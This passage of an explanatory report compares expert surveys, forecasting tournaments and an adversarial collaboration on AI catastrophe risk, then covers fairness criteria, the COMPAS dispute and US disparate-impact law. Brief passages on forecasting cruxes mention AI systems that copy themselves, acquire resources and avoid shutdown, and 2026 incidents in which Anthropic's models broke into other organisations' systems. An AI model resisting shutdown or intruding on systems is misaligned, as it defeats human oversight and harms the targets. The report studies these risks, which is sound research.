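Survey respondents usually don't learn what the others think, or why. Two research teams have tried procedures in which experts on AI risk read one another's reasons and can respond to them. A team based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland ran a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which participants see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that rewarded forecasters for persuading one another. It then ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify what evidence would change their minds.

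### A Delphi study of 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 kinds of risk. The list comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers collected 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and sorted most of them into 24 categories. It includes discrimination, unequal performance across groups, unreliable systems, cyberattacks and AI that pursues its own goals, so one questionnaire covered the main worries of all three research communities.

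To recruit experts, the team emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached its professional networks, and put a self-nomination form online. Experts needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk, which could include policy documents and widely read preprints. Of the 826 people the team emailed or learned of through nominations, 163 completed the survey. Roughly 100 others must have come through the open form or the networks, and nobody knows how many people saw those invitations and ignored them.

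The first round, in September 2025, collected ratings and optional written reasons. Before the rounds in October and November, participants received charts of the panel's ratings, the anonymised comments, and comment summaries written with a language model's help. The organisers pre-filled each person's previous answers, which saved time but made keeping an answer easier than changing it. In all, 214 people (79%) finished all three rounds.

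Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage that can't be measured in money, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, with no new safeguards specific to AI, and once for a scenario in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest overall severity.

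| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic efforts, five still exceeded 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None fell below 5%. The order of the top five is unreliable because their intervals overlap and their average severity scores range only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5.

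These numbers are easy to misuse. Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts for the chance that at least one of the risks would cause a catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high, since catastrophes are likely to be correlated. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined probability would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The categories also overlap, and an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon would fit two of the top three. The team describes the figures as a summary of what experts believe, but MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the study, omits that qualification when it states in its top takeaways that 18 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe.

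Experts may also have imagined different catastrophes, so two who expected the same events could still give different probabilities. The financial threshold for a catastrophe was a loss of $100 billion, while the political threshold was a worldwide loss of democracy, which is arguably much worse. The team originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after people testing the questionnaire found it too low, because some risks already cost more than that each year. The change left a gap, so a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".

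### When ratings count as consensus

The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable seven kinds of actor were to each risk and how responsible each was for dealing with it. The actors included developers of general-purpose AI, governance bodies such as governments and regulators, users, and "affected stakeholders", who feel the effects of AI decisions without necessarily using the system. For these ratings, Saeri and colleagues defined consensus as at least 90% of ratings falling within one point of the median and more than 60% falling exactly on it.

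Suppose 100 experts rate the vulnerability of users to some risk. Four choose level 2, 12 choose level 3, 66 choose level 4 and 18 choose level 5. The median is 4, with 96 ratings within one point of it and 66 exactly on it, so the panel has reached consensus. Now suppose ten of the experts move from level 4 to level 3:

| Panel | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Within one point of 4 | Exactly 4 | Consensus |
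|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 12 | 66 | 18 | 96% | 66% | Yes |
| Ten experts move | 4 | 22 | 56 | 18 | 96% | 56% | No |

The median is still 4 and no one's rating has changed much, but the ratings no longer count as consensus. The result also depends on which version of the rule is used. The second threshold is 60% in the methods section but 50% in a supplementary file, and both panels would pass at 50%.

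Among the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), 81% reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. That is probably true, but arithmetic may explain some of the gap. For the median to be 5, more than half of the experts must have chosen 5, which brings the panel close to the 60% threshold. A median of 3 doesn't require a majority at level 3. If 30% choose level 2, 40% choose level 3 and 30% choose level 4, everyone is within one point of the median, but the panel still fails to reach consensus. The 90% condition, however, is harder to meet at the top of the scale, where only levels 4 and 5 count as close.

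The experts considered users and affected stakeholders highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all 24 risks. They gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies. Some participants disagreed. One compared AI to a knife and argued that if the law blamed manufacturers for stabbings, they would make only blunt knives. Another wanted cloud companies to take more responsibility, because their prices determine how much bias checking a small developer can afford. Saeri and colleagues think that better evidence could resolve much of the disagreement about vulnerability, but that the disagreement about responsibility is largely about values.

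The panel remained divided on two other matters. All the experts could name up to three risks that worried them most, and only 26.8% chose the most popular, weapons and cyberattacks. Centralisation of power followed with 23.5%, and large-scale disinformation and surveillance with 22.1%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity. The experts also differed sharply over the chance of catastrophe, especially from misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities and centralised power, which are hard to judge from past events. Saeri and colleagues write that the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements.

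### Who was on the panel

The panel included policy advisers, risk managers and AI ethics specialists, so it was broader than the group of conference authors whom AI Impacts surveys. But people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and each expert rated the severity of only the risks they specialised in. About 79% of participants came from Europe or North America, while two gave their region as Africa and three as Latin America or the Caribbean. Nine worked at leading AI companies. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the authors say it had no influence on the analysis.

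The panel judged members of the public to be among the most vulnerable, but nobody took part as a member of the public. One panellist argued that a person refused a loan because of a biased system is far more exposed than the bank that uses it. Experts can recognise this exposure without knowing how much harm the refusal does. Another panellist objected to making affected people responsible for reducing risks, since they lack the power to do it. Although this is a good reason not to blame them, it doesn't justify excluding them from decisions about how severe a risk is.

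### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to extreme risks, because forecasters learn slowly whether they were right and early signs of long-run outcomes are hard to find. Karger and Tetlock then helped run a different kind of tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were a mix of superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics.

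Participants worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. In principle, this gives participants a motive to explain unpopular views well, whereas an ordinary tournament gives them a motive to keep useful information private.

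The two groups ended far apart on AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues on the follow-up project, says the AI experts' median estimates were a 12% chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2100 and a 3% chance of human extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, although they often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

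Even the tournament experts' 12% is below the Delphi panel's 21.5% for a much shorter period, but the tournament used a much higher death threshold. Saeri and colleagues compare their threshold of a million deaths with the tournament's 800 million, and report that tournament estimates for 2030 range from 0.01% to 0.35%. The panels also differed, so the difference in thresholds may not explain the whole gap.

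Some readers blamed the participants for the failure to converge. In *The Extinction Tournament*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested that many of them had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, might not be enough for even clever people to absorb them. One participant noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, and another reported that discussion within teams had dwindled over the months.

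### How the forecasts compare with events

Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, by the organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, compares these answers with the predictions. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the AI progress that happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
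|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematical problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters predicted that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal in 2035, and the experts predicted 2030. The other results give little reason to trust the experts' extinction estimates more, although people who worry about AI could argue that the AI forecasts do. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. The experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million,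 but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Participants with better short-term records did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The four AI results are also not really independent tests, because the rapid improvement of language models drove all four, and a forecaster who missed it would have been wrong on each.

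Individual participants, whether experts or superforecasters, failed to beat simple forecasts that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which favours such forecasts, though assuming no change would have done badly on AI benchmarks. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. Experts who fail to persuade one another can therefore still produce a useful joint forecast, at least on questions like these.

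The answers to the next large group of questions are due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### An adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its next project partly to test the complaints about the tournament. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI, and *Risk Analysis* published an article on the results in 2025. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The organisers expected the concerned participants to put the chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) above 10%. They found many of these participants through staff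 at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum and met in pairs by video every two weeks, usually with a moderator, to summarise each other's views and look for "cruxes", questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change someone's estimate of the long-term risk. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive for AI, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no comparable sceptical reading for the concerned participants, so the project tested more thoroughly whether the sceptics would change their minds than whether the concerned participants would.

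| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not really move in either direction. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4, so those three might well have lowered their estimates without the project. Only one of the six cited anything resembling a new argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

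Adversarial collaborations on other subjects have mixed results too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported that they had not, and 41% gave complicated answers, such as that each theory had "evolved a bit".

### Why the two groups still disagreed

At the end of the project, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides. Each group's account of its opponents' case largely matched what the opponents had written, so ignorance of the other side's case was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. Concerned participants could explain, for instance, that killing every human would be very hard and that many separate things would have to go wrong, and sceptics that nobody knows how to make a very capable AI reliably share human aims.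 Some participants still felt misunderstood, and people can restate an argument without appreciating how strong it is.

Different expectations about the next few years explained surprisingly little of the disagreement. The researchers scored each crux by how much each possible answer would change a person's belief, weighted by the probability of that answer. Suppose Alice puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20%, and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. If that event would raise her estimate to 28%, its not happening must lower her estimate to about 15.7%, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%. Someone who starts at 0.1%, like the median sceptic, can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or higher, so sceptics were bound to expect small changes.

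The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Concerned participants gave this a 25% chance by 2030 and sceptics 1%. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Yet the researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 1.2 percentage points. The 2026 incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems are related evidence, but breaking into a system falls well short of what the question describes.

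Several popular topics were poor cruxes. Typical members of both groups would learn almost nothing about existential risk from finding out whether AI speeds up US economic growth by 2030 or whether governments require companies to test models before release.

Other people's opinions were among the most informative cruxes. If highly respected alignment researchers became less worried by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, and if they did not, it would be about 32%. The median sceptic's estimate would not change in either case. Sceptics would respond instead to their own peers, with a median of 1% if superforecasters as a group became more worried and 0.02% otherwise. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would probably move because a change of mind among people they trust would signal new evidence, not because they want to conform. Even so, each group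 was prepared to defer to experts of its own kind, which helps to explain how two well-informed groups can keep disagreeing for years.

The two groups also reasoned differently about the future. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Events before 2030 could not easily refute either starting point.

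### Which disagreements discussion reduced

In the adversarial collaboration, discussion mainly helped the two sides identify what they disagreed about. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They also gave similar median probabilities, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics, to a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and widespread misery. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Much of the apparent dispute about whether AI is dangerous was about how soon it would be. However, the 40% and 30% figures are close partly because the question was broader. The median probabilities that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100 were still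 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics.

Some participants also found that their disagreement had fewer practical consequences than they had assumed. One sceptic considered even a 1% risk high. Another participant saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die, since both were far too large. People who agree that either risk is far too large can support the same safeguards without agreeing on the probability, as in the agreements on procedure that Stix and Maas recommend.

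The effect of the Delphi rounds is harder to determine. The strong agreement in November that developers bear most of the responsibility is not evidence that discussion persuaded anyone, because the experts may have already agreed in September. About a fifth of them left before the end, and if dissenters were more likely to leave, agreement would have risen without anyone changing their mind. Discussion could at least clear up misunderstandings of the definitions, one benefit Saeri and colleagues claim for the method.

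None of the three procedures brought experts close to a shared probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that their Delphi study could not. Based on the evidence from 2023, it is more likely to help experts on both sides explain why they disagree. They may not agree on a probability until events occur that both sides would accept as evidence.

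## Debate across disciplines and the legacy of anti-discrimination law

The sceptics and concerned experts who argued about extinction will have to wait years for events that might settle the matter, but researchers in fair machine learning usually already have records of whom a system scored, what score each person received and what happened afterwards. They can agree on every number in those records and still dispute whether the system is fair, because they disagree about which numbers should match across groups. Computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists debate that question together, and anti-discrimination law has given them a shared starting point.

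### Competing definitions of fairness

Some researchers define fairness as treating similar individuals similarly. Others define it for groups and compare rates of acceptance or error, for example between men and women. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) sets out four group definitions for tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups |
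|---|---|
| Calibration | The share who reoffend among people with the same score |
| Predictive parity | The share who reoffend among people rated high-risk |
| Error rate balance | The share rated high-risk among people who do not reoffend, and the share rated low-risk among people who do |
| Statistical parity | The share rated high-risk |

These definitions have different origins. Researchers in educational and psychological testing have long used calibration to check tests for bias. Statistical parity suits hiring and admissions, where an institution may want, or be legally required, to accept the same proportion of each group. Chouldechova sets it aside for criminal justice because it is hard to justify rating equal shares of two groups as dangerous if the groups reoffend at different rates.

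A programmer can pursue any of these criteria by adjusting the data before training, constraining the model during training or changing its outputs afterwards. Dean and colleagues point out that choosing a criterion is a moral judgement about which biases matter. Researchers in the field disagree about how far mathematics should frame that judgement. Some complain that a culture of "mathiness" makes their colleagues insensitive to social context. Others have combined technical work with legal ideas that have little to do with rates, such as recourse, meaning what a person can do after an unfavourable decision.

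### The argument over COMPAS

A dispute over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) drew public attention to most of these definitions. COMPAS is a commercial tool from the company Northpointe that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Most people entering jail in Broward County, Florida, answer its questionnaire, and the software converts their answers into scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county mainly uses the scores to decide whom to release before trial.

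ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method behind the *Machine Bias* investigation. The reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They checked a random sample of 400 cases and found errors in 3.75%. They counted someone as reoffending if a new offence, other than a traffic ticket, led to a jail booking within two years, the period used in Northpointe's own guide. To compare the algorithm's errors, they used the 7,214 people for whom they had enough information and counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

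| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, rated low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, rated low | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, rated higher | 1,369 | 505 |
| Rated higher, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated low, among those who reoffended | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher | 63% | 59% |

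ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have received a higher-risk score. White defendants who reoffended were much more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to have received a low score. Even after the reporters adjusted for prior crimes, age, sex and later reoffending, Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score.

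Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* unequivocally rejected ProPublica's conclusions. The company had reanalysed the same data and found predictive parity, meaning that a higher-risk rating meant roughly the same thing for a Black defendant as for a white one. ProPublica's own figures of 63% and 59% support this. Flores and colleagues, who also criticised ProPublica's analysis, tested COMPAS and found that it was calibrated.

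Part of the dispute was technical. Some critics thought that ProPublica had set the cutoff for "higher risk" too low, but Chouldechova found a large gap in error rates even when she counted only scores of 8 and above. Northpointe also objected that one analysis included people with less than two years of records. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that the statistical method used in that analysis takes time into account. These points could change the numbers a little, but the two sides were mostly defending different definitions of fairness. Hamilton (2019), a criminologist and legal scholar, analyses the episode as a "discursive conflict" and treats the choice of error measure as one of the strategies in it.

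### Why the two criteria conflict

Chouldechova showed that one equation connects the quantities each side was using:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high-risk. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk.

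For example, a tool might have a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, the base rate is 50%, so 500 people reoffend and the tool identifies 350 of them. Since 70% of its high-risk ratings are correct, it must have rated 500 people high-risk, including 150 of the 500 who do not reoffend. The false positive rate is therefore 30%. In the second group, the base rate is 25%, so 250 people reoffend. The tool identifies 175 of them and wrongly flags 75 of the 750 who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 10%. The equation gives the same answers: 1 × 3/7 × 0.7 = 0.30 for the first group, and 1/3 × 3/7 × 0.7 = 0.10 for the second.

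A developer could instead set the false positive rate at 20% in both groups and leave the false negative rate at 30%. A high-risk rating would then be correct 78% of the time in the first group but only 54% of the time in the second. A judge who treated the two ratings alike would detain people in the second group on much weaker evidence.

In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had had the same positive predictive value (61%) and false negative rate (37%) for each group as it had for all defendants together, its false positive rates would still have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. So most of the 21-point gap that ProPublica found would have appeared in any equally accurate tool of this kind. The rest arose because COMPAS missed white reoffenders more often.

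At about the same time, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that give each person a probability. Unless the base rates are equal or the tool predicts perfectly, it cannot meet three conditions at once: calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups.

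A little algebra shows why. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *x* the average score of its reoffenders and *y* the average score of its non-reoffenders. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)y = p(1 − x). If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the ratio of *p* to 1 − *p* must be too, so the groups have the same base rate. The exception is perfect prediction, where *x* = 1 and *y* = 0 and both sides of the equation are zero whatever the base rate. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

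### What the proofs settled and what they left open

No improved version of COMPAS could meet both ProPublica's and Northpointe's standards of fairness so long as base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. The result does not depend on the method of prediction, so a judge who estimates risk without software is under the same constraint. At least three teams reached versions of this conclusion at around the same time, and anyone who can follow the algebra can check it themselves. None of the procedures for estimating the chance of extinction has produced agreement this firm.

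But a proof that two criteria conflict doesn't show which one to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly declined to recommend one. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and her analysis shows that the effect of a score's errors depends heavily on how officials use it. She considers a policy that gives the maximum penalty to everyone rated high-risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between two groups' average penalties is then the gap between the maximum and minimum, multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's rates, and penalties of twelve months and none, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who would not reoffend (12 × 0.214). Some courts, however, use risk scores to decide who receives help to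 avoid reoffending. A high score is then more like a benefit, and the group with more false positives receives more help.

People also disagree about how bad each error is. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. Someone who spent months in jail because of a mistaken rating might well dispute those figures.

Even the base rates are uncertain, because ProPublica's data recorded arrests, not crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, part of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing. A tool could then be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still exaggerate how much crime Black defendants commit. ProPublica quotes a 2013 study of another risk score, in which researchers suspected that bias in the justice system might distort the measurement of "true" recidivism. The mathematics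 takes the base rates as given, so sociologists and lawyers have more to contribute on how well arrests measure crime than the people who wrote the proofs.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Chouldechova uses "disparate impact" to mean any unintended and disproportionate harm to a group. The term is narrower in US employment law, where it refers to a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification.

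The disparate impact doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. The company required a high-school diploma or passing scores on aptitude and intelligence tests for jobs in its best-paid departments. According to *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination* (Paretti, 2025), White employees were almost ten times as likely as Black employees to qualify. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled that good intentions did not excuse requirements with no significant connection to doing the job.

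In 1991 Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against discrimination at work. A worker who sues must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

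The four-fifths rule is a rough test for whether a disparity is worth examining. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Regulators generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. If hiring software accepts 60 of 100 white applicants and 42 of 100 Black applicants, the ratio is 42/60, or 0.70, which is below 0.80.

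The four-fifths rule appeals to software developers because a program can check it, and it amounts to statistical parity with some tolerance. Some companies that sell AI hiring tools rely on it in their bias audits. But none of the three stages of a Title VII claim includes an 80% threshold, and the National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) describes adverse-impact analysis as a statistical method, not a theory of discrimination. An employer may have a good defence with a selection-rate ratio of 0.70, and could in principle lose with a ratio of 0.85 if a worker proves that a better alternative existed.

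The ratio can also hide large differences in failure rates. If 98% of one group and 80% of another pass a test, the ratio is 0.82 and the test satisfies the rule, although people in the second group fail ten times as often. A developer who adjusts a model until it reaches 0.80 has not shown that the model measures anything the job requires.

Title VII covers employment, so it did not govern Broward County's use of COMPAS. Under the US Constitution, someone challenging a neutral law must show that it had a discriminatory purpose, because a heavier burden on one race does not by itself make the law invalid. Researchers who accused COMPAS of disparate impact were therefore making a moral argument by analogy with employment law. The analogy was persuasive partly because federal agencies enforced the disparate impact doctrine in employment.

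### The US retreat since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". That September, Paretti reported, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, was about to close almost every complaint that rested on disparate impact alone. Complainants could still sue their employers themselves.

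The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel gave a fuller argument in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026). It argued that almost every hiring method affects some groups more than others, so employers who fear liability for the disparity itself will make decisions by race to avoid it. Its leading example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, set aside a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The office concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional and that the law should cover only practices that suggest intentional discrimination.

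The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* calls the 2025 order a fundamental misunderstanding of the law. *Ricci* also allows a milder reading. The Supreme Court ruled against New Haven because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case, so existing law already restrained employers who overreacted to a disparity. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the city felt the pressure anyway.

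The difference matters a great deal for the hiring software that accepts 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants. Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer who kept using it would need a validation study showing that its results relate to job performance. Under the Justice Department's interpretation, selection procedures are presumed job-related, and the employer has to show only that the software is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. A rejected applicant would have to prove that the software caused the gap and identify an alternative that works equally well, which is difficult for someone who cannot inspect the software.

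Fixing the software could also be risky. The Justice Department's lawyers regard even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. By that reasoning, a company that retrained its model to raise the ratio to 0.80 might face a claim from white applicants. Much technical work in fair machine learning consists of such adjustments.

The Justice Department's opinion is neither a statute nor a court ruling, but the agencies are acting on the same view:

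- The EEOC adopted an enforcement plan on 4 June 2026 that puts intentional discrimination first, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026).
- On 16 October it sent the White House a final rule withdrawing the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, which probably include the four-fifths rule. It had not published the rule by early December.
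- On 28 October its commissioners voted 2–1 to withdraw guidance that had discouraged employers from rejecting everyone with a criminal record, as Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026) reports.
- On 9 November it sent the White House another final rule, which would end the annual reports on the race and sex of employees that large private employers have filed for nearly 60 years.

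Title VII has not changed, and private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims. Several states are moving in the opposite direction from the federal government. Fourteen state attorneys general issued joint guidance affirming that the doctrine remains enforceable, New Jersey adopted rules that cover automated hiring tools, and Illinois prohibits the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect. A December 2025 executive order asserts that federal AI policy overrides state regulation, so the future of the state rules on AI tools is uncertain.

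The loss of data may affect researchers more than the loss of enforcement, because nobody can calculate a selection ratio or a false positive rate for a group without knowing who belongs to it. Duane Morris' later article, *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026), warns employers that the EEOC now sees collecting data on race and sex as a possible aid to discrimination, so collecting it voluntarily carries legal risk. Yet the agencies that dropped disparate-impact rules for federally funded programmes still expect organisations to keep their data, because the same statistics can help to prove intentional discrimination. A cautious employer could therefore decide either to keep such records or to stop keeping them.

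The law now does less to settle which of the equations matters. A researcher who finds a ratio of 0.70 in an American company's software can still cite the statute and the possibility of a private lawsuit, but can no longer expect the main federal enforcement agency to act on it.

### Who takes part in the debate

Dean and colleagues described fair machine learning in 2021 as the community most attentive to people with little power. They based this on the field's principles and arguments, not on data about who publishes at FAccT, where those researchers live or who funds the conference. The academics they had in mind come from a wider range of disciplines than the researchers AI Impacts surveys, but would not normally include defendants or rejected job applicants.

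The COMPAS dispute partly tests their claim, and in some respects it was very open. Journalists started it, and Northpointe and the academics who joined in could all work from the records ProPublica had released, which depended on Florida's strong open-records laws. Nobody needed a publication at a leading conference to take part, though some statistical training helped. By contrast, a 2013 review of 19 risk assessment methods, cited by ProPublica, found that in most cases only one or two US studies had examined a tool's validity, and that the tool's developers had often conducted those studies.

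Most of the people COMPAS scored entered the debate only as data. The statistical analyses used their questionnaire scores and arrest records but not their opinions about which kind of error was worse, although they had the most to lose from either. Participatory projects try to correct this by giving affected people a part in decisions about a system. The debate was also American, drawing on records and racial categories from one Florida county and on terms from US law. On this evidence, the 2021 claim holds for the range of disciplines and for outsiders with technical skills, but is much weaker for the people a system affects.

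Those people might prefer not to use the tool at all, an option that a choice between fairness criteria leaves out. Andrus and colleagues describe the community as increasingly willing to discuss this option, and give police use of facial recognition as an example. Dean and colleagues add that if the usual process of contesting and revising a system would itself cause harm, as it might with facial recognition, researchers may judge the application unfit for machine learning.

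The impossibility proofs give some support to refusing to use risk scores, since any imperfect score will be unfair by at least one reasonable standard when base rates differ between groups. But a county that abandoned COMPAS and kept detaining people based on a judge's own estimate of their risk would face the same conflict between standards, and outsiders would probably find it harder to detect. To avoid the conflict, the county would have to stop detaining people based on predictions.

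## Including affected people and the general public

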